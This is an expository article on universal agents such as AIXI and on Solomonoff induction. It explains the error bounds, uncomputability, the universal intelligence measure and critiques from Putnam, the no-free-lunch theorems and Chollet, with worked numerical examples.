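# AIXI and other universal agents as models of general intelligence

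## What is a universal agent, and what is it meant to explain?

A universal agent is a mathematical rule for choosing actions. It should learn to do well in any environment a computer program could simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. No computer, however fast, can carry out the calculation AIXI requires. Researchers study it as an ideal because it defines exactly what a generally intelligent system would do with unlimited computation, and because they can prove theorems about it.

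In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) imagines a computer with unlimited computing power. Perfect chess would be trivial on that machine, because a program could play out every possible game. Driving a car would not be trivial, because nobody has precisely defined the driving problem. Hutter offers AIXI as the missing definition for driving and every other problem. The theory therefore describes what intelligent behaviour would be, without claiming to explain how brains or current machines produce it.

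### Actions, percepts and rewards

Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), written under Hutter's supervision, illustrates the basic set-up with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise, and then the next round begins.

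The player is the agent and the guess is its action. The coins, together with whoever tosses them and pays out, make up the environment, which is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. After each guess the player receives a percept, which consists of an observation (how many heads) and a reward (nothing or a dollar). A policy is a rule that takes the whole history of actions and percepts so far and gives the next action. Two examples are "always guess one" and "keep count of the heads, and change the guess if the coins look biased". With fair coins, the first policy is the best possible and earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads turn up in 81 per cent of rounds and exactly one head in 18 per cent, so the player should guess two.

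There are few limits on the agent or the environment in this exchange. The environment may be random, and its responses may depend on everything the agent has done. Legg's examples include playing chess, landing an aeroplane and writing an award-winning novel. But the environment must be computable, meaning that some program could generate its responses or their probabilities, and every goal must be given to the agent as a numerical reward. Hutter singles out the reward because he expects that people will eventually play the part of the environment and will want to dictate what counts as good.

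"As much reward as possible" is still vague, because it leaves out time. Legg compares two agents. One finds a way to earn 0.5 per cycle immediately and sticks to it. The other experiments for ninety cycles at an average of 0.1, then earns 1 per cycle for good. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 50 to 19; after 1,000 it trails by 500 to 919. To settle such comparisons, theorists multiply the reward r in cycle i by a discount γ, usually one that shrinks as i grows, and define the value of a policy π in an environment μ as the expected sum:

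V(π, μ) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …]

If each cycle counts α times as much as the one before, the patient agent has the higher value only when α exceeds about 0.991. Whoever sets the problem has to choose α, because nothing in the environment determines it.

### Programs, simplicity and prediction

The theory measures the complexity of an environment by the length of a program, so it needs a standard computer. A Turing machine is an idealised computer, devised by the mathematician Alan Turing, that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written for any other. Legg points out that a laptop with infinite memory that never broke down would do just as well. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines. Each has a private work tape and writes on a separate tape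 that the other reads.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine, produce it. A very short program can produce an endless row of ones. The digits of π look patternless, but a short program can produce them too, though Legg estimates that it is at least ten times as long as the one for the ones. A long record of fair coin tosses almost never has a program much shorter than the record.

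Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones that fixed number can be larger than K itself. A worse problem is that no program can compute K in general. A very short program for some string may take so long to run that nobody can tell whether it will ever finish.

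A universal agent predicts using a Bayesian mixture, which is an average of many hypotheses' predictions, each weighted by its probability before the data and by how well it has fitted the data since. In one of Legg's examples, a coin may have two tails, two heads, or one of each, and a predictor starts by giving each possibility a probability of 1/3. Four tosses then come up heads, which rules out the two-tailed coin. The ordinary coin had a 1 in 16 chance of producing this run and the two-headed coin was certain to, so their probabilities become 1/17 and 16/17. The mixture's probability of another head is 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2, or 33/34. A universal agent does the same with all computable environments, starting from a prior that favours short programs.

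Log loss measures how good such a prediction is. A predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened has a loss of −log₂ p bits. For the predictor above, the loss is 0.04 bits if the fifth toss is a head and 5.1 bits if it is a tail, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Engineers train language models to reduce this quantity, which also measures compression. Legg put the best text compressors of 2008 at about 1.5 bits per character of English, compared with about 1 for people guessing with all their knowledge of the world.

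Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. Suppose the coin was fair all along. The best predictor has an expected log loss of 1 bit per toss, since a fair coin is unpredictable. The predictor that has seen four heads has an expected loss of 2.57 bits on the next toss, so the KL divergence is the difference, 1.57 bits.

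### What "universal" claims

The word "universal" describes the range of environments the agent is built for. It does not mean that the agent gets the best result in each of them, which no agent could do. Suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful rewards forever, the other leads to no reward ever, and the agent cannot go back. In a second environment, the doors are swapped. If the agent has no hint about which environment it is in, either door would leave it without reward forever in one of them. If it tosses a coin, it risks choosing the bad door in both. An agent built only for the first environment would choose the right door there but the wrong door in the second.

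So the claim has to be about performance across the class. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, states that AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more. An agent with a high average can still do disastrously in particular environments, or lose to a specialist. Genewein and colleagues accept that a large neural network may well do better than AIXI on a given set of benchmarks, but they expect AIXI to overtake it as the set of tasks grows towards everything computable, provided both have learned from the same data.

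### From 1964 to the 2024 textbook

The predictive half of the theory came first. Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that most histories treat as the birth of artificial intelligence, wanted a principled way to assign probabilities before seeing any data. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, derived them from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print a given sequence. The paper contained few rigorous results and attracted little notice. Andrey Kolmogorov independently reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, an obituary, says that Solomonoff's work gained wider attention only when Kolmogorov began referring to it in 1968. The complexity measure is named after Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff had priority. The theorem that made the predictor famous, which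 limits its total error, followed in 1978.

Solomonoff's predictor observes a sequence but cannot affect it. In 2000, Hutter put the same kind of mixture inside a planner, so that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture. His 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out the theory at length.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned the construction into a scale for intelligence. An agent's score is its expected reward over all computable environments, again with more weight on the simple ones. This formalises an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which Legg distilled from a survey of earlier proposals. AIXI gets the highest score by construction, so its score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation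 of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a computer can only approach the score in the limit, which makes the measure hard to turn into a practical test.

Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues introduced the first substantial working approximation of AIXI around 2010. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a single agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and Kuhn poker (a very small card game) by trial and error, without being given the rules. He thought this had finally quieted the complaint that the subject was only a theory. The agent showed that the theory could yield a program that learns, but the games were small, and this line of work did not become the main way to build capable systems. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, covered the field in a 500-page textbook with algorithms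 for readers to implement, and the publisher's description still calls AIXI the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. Two years later, Genewein and colleagues conceded that universal AI theory is arguably not what mainly drives modern AI. They compare it with thermodynamics, since knowing thermodynamics does not immediately enable anyone to build a combustion engine.

### Two kinds of confidence

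The usefulness of a theory that nobody can run depends on which of two beliefs it is meant to support. One is that a method would produce general intelligence if it had enough data and computation. The other is that a particular capable system, about to go into use, will do what its makers claim. The two are easy to confuse because the system was usually built using the method.

The coin game shows the difference between them. One method is to count heads and make whichever guess the count favours. There is a proof that, as long as the coins keep a fixed bias, the observed frequencies settle down to the true ones and the player ends up making the best guess for that bias, whatever it is. Suppose someone runs this method for a thousand rounds on fair coins and then switches off the counting. The resulting player will almost certainly guess one in every round from then on. If it then plays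 with coins that each land heads nine times in ten, it earns 18 cents a round, when guessing two would earn 81. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only to a player that goes on learning for as many rounds as it needs.

Genewein and colleagues make the corresponding point about AIXI. Because it is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a neural network's design together with its training procedure. A trained model should instead be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. A theorem about AIXI therefore applies primarily to learning methods. Applying it to a particular trained model requires further assumptions: that the training approximated the ideal, that it went on long enough, and that the model now faces the kind of environment the theorem covers. The last two assumptions fail in the coin game.

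Testing a player in one environment also may not show whether its method works in others. Ten thousand test rounds with fair coins would firmly establish that the purchased player earns 50 cents a round with fair coins. They would not show whether counting heads works with biased coins, because a player that always guessed one, without counting anything, would have earned the same score.

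## Why does Solomonoff's predictor learn every computable pattern?

Counting heads works in the coin game because the coins keep a fixed bias. It would fail on a device that alternated heads and tails, because the count would settle at half and half and the player would keep treating a perfectly predictable sequence as a fair coin. Solomonoff's predictor can learn many more kinds of pattern. It receives bits one at a time and gives a probability for each bit before it arrives. If some program generates the sequence, or the odds behind it, those probabilities converge to the correct ones. The proof is only a few lines long, but philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about how much it establishes.

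### A prior over programs

A Bayesian mixture needs a starting weight for every hypothesis. There are infinitely many computable hypotheses, so the weights cannot all be equal, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity. The universal prior gives a hypothesis ν the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν's probabilities. Each extra bit of program halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present this as a union of two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, so no computable hypothesis gets a weight of zero. Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest theory, so hypotheses with long programs start with very little.

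The weights must add up to at most 1. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if every string counted as a program, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1 and the whole sum would be infinite. To prevent this, the predictor allows only programs that are not the beginning of any other program. The sum is then at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality, which Bédard (2025) proves in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. Each program can be read as the opening digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1, and the fractions that start with a given n-bit program fill an interval of length 2^(−n). Because no program begins another, these intervals do not overlap, so their lengths cannot add up to more than 1. For example, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 fill the whole range, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

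Another way to reach much the same prior is to run a random program. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, defines the universal probability of a string as the chance that a universal machine prints something starting with that string when fair coin flips supply its program. The flips produce any particular n-bit program with probability 2^(−n), so strings with short programs turn up more often.

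Suppose the reference machine has a 2-bit program for "fair coin" and a 3-bit program for "all ones". Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. If these were the only hypotheses, the mixture would initially give a one probability 2/3. After four ones, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigns to the data gives 1/64 for "fair coin" and 8/64 for "all ones". The posterior probability of "all ones" is then 8/9, and the probability of another one is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, about 0.94.

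Solomonoff's predictor does this with every computable hypothesis at once. It gives a string x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

and its probability that the next bit is a one is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is the string x with a one added at the end.

### The error bound

Call the true source of the data μ. If μ is computable, then w(μ)μ(x) is one of the terms in the sum. The other terms cannot be negative, so

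ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x)

This property is called dominance, and the rest of the proof follows from it. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so their log losses add up. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides of the inequality therefore shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds μ's by at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this holds on every sequence, including those that μ would be very unlikely to produce.

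If the ones continue forever, the toy mixture gives them probabilities of 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 9/10, 17/18 and so on. The product of these probabilities shrinks towards 1/3, the share "all ones" started with, but stays above it. The total loss over an endless sequence therefore stays within the limit of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

The next step is to average the extra log loss over all the sequences μ might generate, which gives the KL divergence summed over every prediction. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of a single prediction is always at least as large as its squared error, meaning the squared gap between the mixture's probability and the true one, added up over the possible next symbols. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, puts the pieces together for any finite set of symbols:

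total expected squared error ≤ total KL divergence ≤ ln(1/w(μ)) = K(μ) × ln 2

The limit does not depend on the length of the sequence. For an environment with a 100-bit program, it is 100 × 0.693, or about 69, whether the predictor sees a thousand bits or a trillion. Because the total error stays finite even over an infinite sequence, the errors must eventually shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities. The limit also restricts how often the predictor can be badly wrong. In the 100-bit environment, the expected number of predictions that miss the true probability by more than 0.1 is below 7,000.

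The limit is proportional to the length of the program. If the shortest program for an environment is a megabyte long, the limit is about 5.5 million. The theorem also doesn't specify when the errors will occur. A source that prints a billion 0s and then 1s forever has a short program, because "a billion" takes few symbols to write. Until the switch, its output is identical to that of a source that prints 0s forever, so the predictor will be almost certain of another 0 when the first 1 arrives. This is consistent with the theorem because the total error stays within the limit.

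Hutter extends the result in two ways. If the hypotheses don't include μ but do include one whose total KL divergence from μ never exceeds c, the limit rises by only c. If the task is to guess the next symbol rather than assign it a probability, the mixture makes more mistakes than a predictor that knows μ, but the number of extra mistakes grows no faster than the square root of the number that predictor makes.

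### How much the reference machine matters

All these numbers depend on the reference machine, but changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. This result is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently. It holds because any program for machine A will run on machine B with an interpreter in front of it, and a second interpreter lets programs for B run on A. If the longer interpreter has 1,000 bits, changing machines alters the limit on total error by at most 693.

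An error bound of 693 is negligible over a billion predictions but useless for a record of fifty bits, because fifty predictions cannot produce that much error anyway. Suppose machine A has a 3-bit program for "all ones" and a 20-bit program for "ten ones, then zeros forever", and on machine B the lengths are swapped. If these are the only two hypotheses, both fit the first ten ones. A predictor based on A then gives odds of about 131,000 to 1 that the next bit is a one, and a predictor based on B gives the same odds for a zero. The eleventh bit settles the disagreement, and the predictor that was wrong incurs 17 bits of log loss, but the theorem doesn't help someone who has to act before seeing that bit.

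Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, somebody could build a universal machine on which that string has a complexity of 1. They regard this as a "philosophical nuisance", since such a machine would need the string built into it. They propose using only "natural" machines, those for which a short interpreter exists on some agreed reference machine. But nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and they accept that picking the most natural one is circular. Solomonoff spent years looking for an objective choice. According to Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, he eventually gave up and treated the choice of machine as prior information that somebody has to supply. The choice matters more for an agent that acts on its predictions, because a bad prior can keep the agent from ever seeing the data that would correct it.

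### Why no computer can run it

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the key argument in 1963, as an attack on Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a value to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, because the predictor is computable and the rule is simple. But the predictor's log loss is at least one bit on every prediction, while a program written for that sequence has no loss.

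The toy mixture of "fair coin" and "all ones" shows how easily this happens. It starts by giving a one the higher probability, so the first bit is a zero. That rules out "all ones", and from then on the mixture gives each value probability one half. If ties always go to zero, the sequence is all zeros, which this predictor will never learn.

Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor, including any that people will build. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable.

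Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the theory rigorous around 1970 in a form that lets a computer at least approach the right answer. The computer runs all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adds up the weights of those that have so far reproduced the data. The running total never falls, and it approaches ξ(x). Levin had to include programs that stop printing partway through, because no general procedure can weed them out, so the probabilities for a zero and a one may add up to slightly less than 1.

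But a prediction is one of these totals divided by another. Both keep rising as the calculation runs, so the ratio may rise or fall. Sterkenburg (2026) proves that no program can approach the predictions steadily from below. A computer can produce guesses that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. Anyone who needs an answer must stop the calculation at some point. If the stopping rule is computable, the resulting predictor is too, so Putnam's construction defeats it.

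*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) combines this with the problem of the reference machine. To the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders usually answer that the predictions converge in the long run. To the charge that the predictor is uncomputable, they answer that it has computable approximations. But different approximations do not always converge with one another, so the second answer undermines the first. Sterkenburg adds that with a suitable reference machine and suitable limits on computation, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. If so, calling a method an approximation gives very little reason to use it.

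### Does it solve the problem of induction?

In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect past patterns to continue. Rathmanner and Hutter think Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. The no-free-lunch theorems, which computer scientists proved in the 1990s, seem to rule out any such solution. The best-known version, by David Wolpert, concerns programs that learn to sort examples into two classes. Averaged over every possible labelling, each program gets exactly half of the unseen examples right.

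The same thing happens with bits. Two of the 32 five-bit strings start with four ones, and one ends in a one and the other in a zero. If all 32 are equally likely, the fifth bit is equally likely to be a one or a zero after four ones, and the toy mixture's confidence of 17/18 is unfounded. A second version of the theorem, which doesn't use averages, is that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. Predicting Putnam's sequence is such a task.

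Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that treating all data sets as equally likely when averaging is a strong assumption, because it implies that the data almost certainly have no pattern. Short programs are so scarce that at most one string in 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself. The paper also proves, in terms of program length, that no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on randomly labelled data once the data set is large enough.

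Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether real data look like that. A trained classifier can serve as a compressor. The compressed labels take as many bits as the classifier's log loss on them, plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. If the total is smaller than the plain list of labels, the labels have a pattern. They found large savings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and on most of the tables of data they tried. For those data sets, at least, the assumption of equal likelihood is false.

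This is a good answer to anyone who cites the theorems to show that general-purpose learning cannot work in practice. It does not answer Hume, because the evidence comes from data people have already collected, and concluding that tomorrow's data will be compressible too requires induction. Rathmanner and Hutter's argument has the same problem when they call the equal-likelihood assumption absurd because it makes the next raven as likely to be white as black. Everyone agrees that the assumption is absurd, but Hume asked what justifies thinking so.

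Solomonoff's predictor also assumes that the source of the data is computable. Hutter considers this assumption very weak, arguing that all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are", but neither he nor Hutter has a proof.

Sterkenburg's 2016 paper proposed avoiding the dispute by applying the computability restriction to predictors instead of to the world. If every method people can devise is computable, dominance guarantees that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any rival method by at most a constant, on any sequence. The mixture would then succeed whenever some method does, and nobody would have to assume that nature follows rules. The idea is attractive but runs into Putnam's argument, because the mixture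 is not itself a method people can carry out. Ten years later Sterkenburg examined the possible repairs and found none that works. He concludes that if computability is a real requirement on predictors, there is no universal prediction method.

### Occam's razor

Some admirers of the theory also claim that it justifies Occam's razor. They argue that because Solomonoff's predictor prefers simple hypotheses and provably converges to the truth, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

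Sterkenburg objects that the proof does not depend on simplicity. The dominance argument requires only that the true hypothesis have a positive weight, however the weights were chosen. In the toy example, one could give "all ones" the weight 1/4 and "fair coin" 1/8, and the predictor would still learn whichever was true. He supports this with a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Hutter that two collections of predictors are identical. The first contains the predictors that result from feeding coin flips to a universal machine, one for each machine. The second contains the Bayesian mixtures over the same broad class of hypotheses, one for each way of assigning positive weights that a computer can approximate from below. He concludes that the supposed preference for simplicity amounts to the assumption that the source is computable, in Levin's slightly widened sense, and that the proof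 shows that the predictor is reliable under that assumption.

Defenders can reply that the weights are less free than this suggests. Hutter argues that 2^(−K) is the best choice, and Kraft's inequality gives a reason to agree. Any computable weighting defines a code in which a hypothesis of weight w has a codeword of about log₂(1/w) bits. The program for the weighting, followed by the codeword, is then a program for the hypothesis. So a complicated hypothesis can have a large weight only if the weighting itself has a long program. The toy example hides this connection between simplicity and good bounds because almost any weights will do for two hypotheses. But complexity depends on the chosen reference machine, and changing the machine may change which hypotheses are favoured. The reply therefore depends on Rathmanner and Hutter's idea of a natural machine, which they were unable to define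 without circularity.

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from random samples, supports a more modest case for the razor. Goldblum and colleagues restate one of its standard results. Suppose a learner picks a rule after seeing n examples drawn independently from one source. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, the rule's error rate on new examples exceeds its rate on those n by no more than

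√((K ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

where K is the length of the rule's program. With 10,000 examples, a 100-bit rule can be at most about 6 percentage points worse than it looked. For a 10,000-bit rule the margin is 59 points, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. The simple rule is no more likely to be true, but its record so far is better evidence of how it will perform.

Sterkenburg has come to defend Occam's razor using this branch of theory. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him calling the argument "an honest epistemic justification", one that does not assume the best hypothesis is simple. The paper finds the razor's wider relevance to decision making unclear.

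## How does AIXI choose its actions?

Solomonoff's predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent sees only the consequences of what it did and may never find out what another action would have brought. AIXI therefore has to plan as well as predict. Hutter took the planning method from decision theory, in which an agent that knows its environment's probabilities looks ahead through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI does the same, using Solomonoff's mixture in place of the probabilities it does not know.

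### The equation

Suppose the agent will act for m cycles and has reached cycle k. Let a stand for an action, e for a percept and r for the reward that comes with the percept. AIXI's next action is then

arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where ℓ(q) is the length of a program q in bits. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, which here means from right to left.

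Each program q is a candidate environment that reads actions and prints percepts. The sum Σ(q) covers the programs that print exactly the percepts the agent has received when given its actual actions, and then print one possible series of further percepts when given one possible series of further actions. AIXI learns only by permanently excluding programs that get any past percept wrong.

Each program that remains has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), as in Solomonoff's prior. The sum of these weights is proportional to the mixture's probability for that imagined future. Although each program is deterministic, AIXI can handle chance. A noisy environment corresponds to a large family of programs that share the same rules, and each program contains a different list of coin tosses.

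The square bracket adds up the rewards in the imagined future. Multiplying this total by the weights makes likely futures count for more. The remaining symbols work backwards from the end of the agent's life. Σ(eₘ) averages over the possible last percepts, max(aₘ) picks the best last action, and the same two steps alternate back to the present. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action instead of its value. The agent performs that action, receives a real percept, and repeats the calculation with the longer history.

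### Why AIXI explores

Suppose five programs fit the history, each four bits long. In all five, a safe action pays 0.5. In two of them a risky action pays 1 every time, and in the other three it never pays anything. The two groups have weights of 2/16 and 3/16, so the probability that the risky action pays is 0.4. (AIXI's equation skips the division by 5/16, because it would rescale every option equally.)

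With one cycle left, the safe action is worth 0.5 and the risky one 0.4, so AIXI plays safe.

With two cycles left, playing safe first teaches the agent nothing. It will play safe again, for a total of 1.0. If it starts with the risky action, there is a 0.4 chance that it receives 1. The three pessimistic programs then drop out, and it repeats the risky action for a total of 2. Otherwise it receives nothing, the two optimistic programs drop out, and it plays safe for a total of 0.5. The expected total is

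0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1

so AIXI tries the risky action.

This result depends on the order of the operations in the equation. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, playing safe twice would be best. Risky then safe has an expected total of 0.9, and risky twice has 0.8. The risky action is worth trying first only because the agent can choose its second action after seeing the first reward, which the equation expresses by alternating max and Σ.

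The equation contains no bonus for exploration. AIXI experiments only as long as it expects to gain at least as much reward as it gives up by doing so. Simpler learning programs often need a separate mechanism to make them explore. For example, one agent that Legg and Hutter describe in *Universal Intelligence* keeps a table of which actions have brought the most reward, and takes a random action one time in ten, however much it has already learned.

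In the example, a failed experiment lowers reward by 0.5 once, and a successful one raises it by 0.5 in every remaining cycle. If AIXI assigns probability p to the risky action succeeding and m cycles remain, it tries the action when p is greater than 1/(m + 1). The threshold is 1/3 with two cycles left and 1/100 with 99 left. Below the threshold, AIXI never tries the risky action, so it never receives the evidence that could raise p. How much it explores therefore depends on its prior as well as the time left.

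### How far ahead to plan

Discounting affects the choice in the same way as a short life. Suppose the agent lives forever, but each cycle counts α times as much as the one before. A successful experiment is then worth 0.5/(1 − α) more than playing safe, and the agent tries the risky action only if α exceeds 1/3. If α is 1/4, for example, it plays safe forever.

An agent with a constant α looks about 1/(1 − α) cycles ahead. At α = 0.95 that is 20 cycles, and a reward of 0.7 a hundred cycles away counts for only about 0.004. No fixed horizon suits every task. Legg and Hutter point out that five moves of foresight are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. In their simplest example, a playground slide, an agent gets a small reward for each cycle it sits at the bottom, none for climbing, and a much larger one for sliding down in the next cycle. With their numbers, climbing and then sliding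 yields over five times as much reward as sitting for two cycles, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom.

Hutter describes AIXI as free of parameters, yet he concedes that the horizon is a significant arbitrary choice. One option is to let the horizon grow with the agent's age. Hutter finds this appealing because people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have lived, but he is uncomfortable with building in any such limit. He prefers to weight the reward in cycle k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function.

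Without a horizon, an agent can end up earning no reward. Hutter imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work, for any l, and earns one unit of reward per day of holiday and nothing for work. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four of rest would earn only 72. The longer it expects to live, the longer it should work first. An agent that expects to live forever can always improve its plan by postponing the holiday, so it works forever and earns nothing. Better prediction would not help, because the agent makes this mistake even if it knows the rules perfectly. Maximising average reward over an endless life does not solve the problem, because no finite number of wasted cycles changes that average. In 2003 Hutter was unsure whether the horizon was a minor detail, provided it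 was long enough, or a central problem for any planning system.

### From an agent to a measure

Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a horizon for their intelligence measure by restricting the environments. They allow only those whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment has its own preference between early and late reward built in. The value V(π, μ) is then simply the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. The policy's intelligence is

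Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

summed over all computable environments of this kind.

Legg and Hutter appeal to intelligence tests to justify giving simple environments more weight. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 is a wrong answer on the test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decision making but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

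Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, scores below the table-keeping agent with random actions because environments with shorter programs get more weight. If the shortest program for the chess environment has 1,000 bits, perfect chess can add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, while an environment with a 10-bit program can add up to 1/1024. The table-keeper picks up easy rewards in many such environments, where Deep Blue can do nothing.

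AIXI gets the maximum score because the measure and the agent use the same weighted average. In the two-cycle example, a policy that always plays safe earns 1 whether or not the risky action pays, so its weighted score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. Always choosing the risky action earns 2 or 0, which gives 0.8. Trying it once and repeating it only if it pays earns 2 or 0.5, which gives 1.1, the same number that AIXI's planning produced. A policy's weighted score over all environments is its expected reward under the mixture. AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises this expectation, so no other policy can score higher, provided the measure and the agent use the same reference machine. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of policies that Hutter had built from AIXI's equations. The maximum score does not show whether AIXI does well in the environment it actually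 faces.

The measure does not depend on how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this by imagining a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. The measure also does not depend on how the agent works inside, so an enormous table of prepared responses would score as well as a reasoner that behaved identically.

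On average, the measure favours sensible choices over lucky ones. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, except at the thirteenth, where a player who says yes is shot. A sensible player will have learned by then to say yes and will be shot, while a player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive. Describing the exception takes extra bits, so this game has less weight than the same game without it, where the sensible player does better.

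### Chollet's objection

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine because its makers can write the skill in by hand or supply more training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have general abilities that made it possible to learn, but a program that plays well may have no such abilities. His extreme case is a table that stores situations with a suitable action for each, and responds to a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game while hardly generalising at all. He also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players found ways to beat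 it reliably.

Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. Each task contributes, roughly,

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The last three quantities are fractions of the information in the shortest adequate solution to the task. Priors are the part the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the part it cannot get from its starting state or from the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. Suppose two systems with priors of 0.1 reach equal skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If one needed experience of 0.4 and the other 0.9, the first gets twice the credit.

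Chollet criticises skill measures in general for counting skill that comes from prior knowledge or training. The criticism appears to apply to Υ, which adds up rewards and subtracts nothing for either. Legg and Hutter had already answered part of it in 2007. They deliberately leave out computational efficiency, but their measure does test how quickly an agent learns from data, because reward counts from the first cycle. In one of their environments, an agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k whenever its action differs from its previous one. An agent that gets no reward for the first ten cycles while it works this out has lost 99.9 per cent of the available reward.

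Defenders can add that building skill at a single task into an agent barely raises its Υ score. Deep Blue was built to play superb chess, and this earns it almost no score. This reply is weaker if a few simple environments decide most of the result. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less. That figure can only be illustrative, since the combined weight of the longer programs depends on the reference machine. Even so, there could be up to about 2^100 such environments, far too many to prepare for one at a time. An engineer who wanted a high score across them would need a compact method that worked in most of them, and such a method would arguably count as general intelligence.

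But Υ doesn't show whether an agent worked out a pattern in two cycles or had it built in by its designer. The agent with the built-in pattern may even score slightly higher. Υ measures how well an agent will do from now on, while Chollet wants to know how it came to do well. Υ is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use a system, but Chollet's question is better for a researcher testing whether a training method produces systems that can adapt to new tasks.

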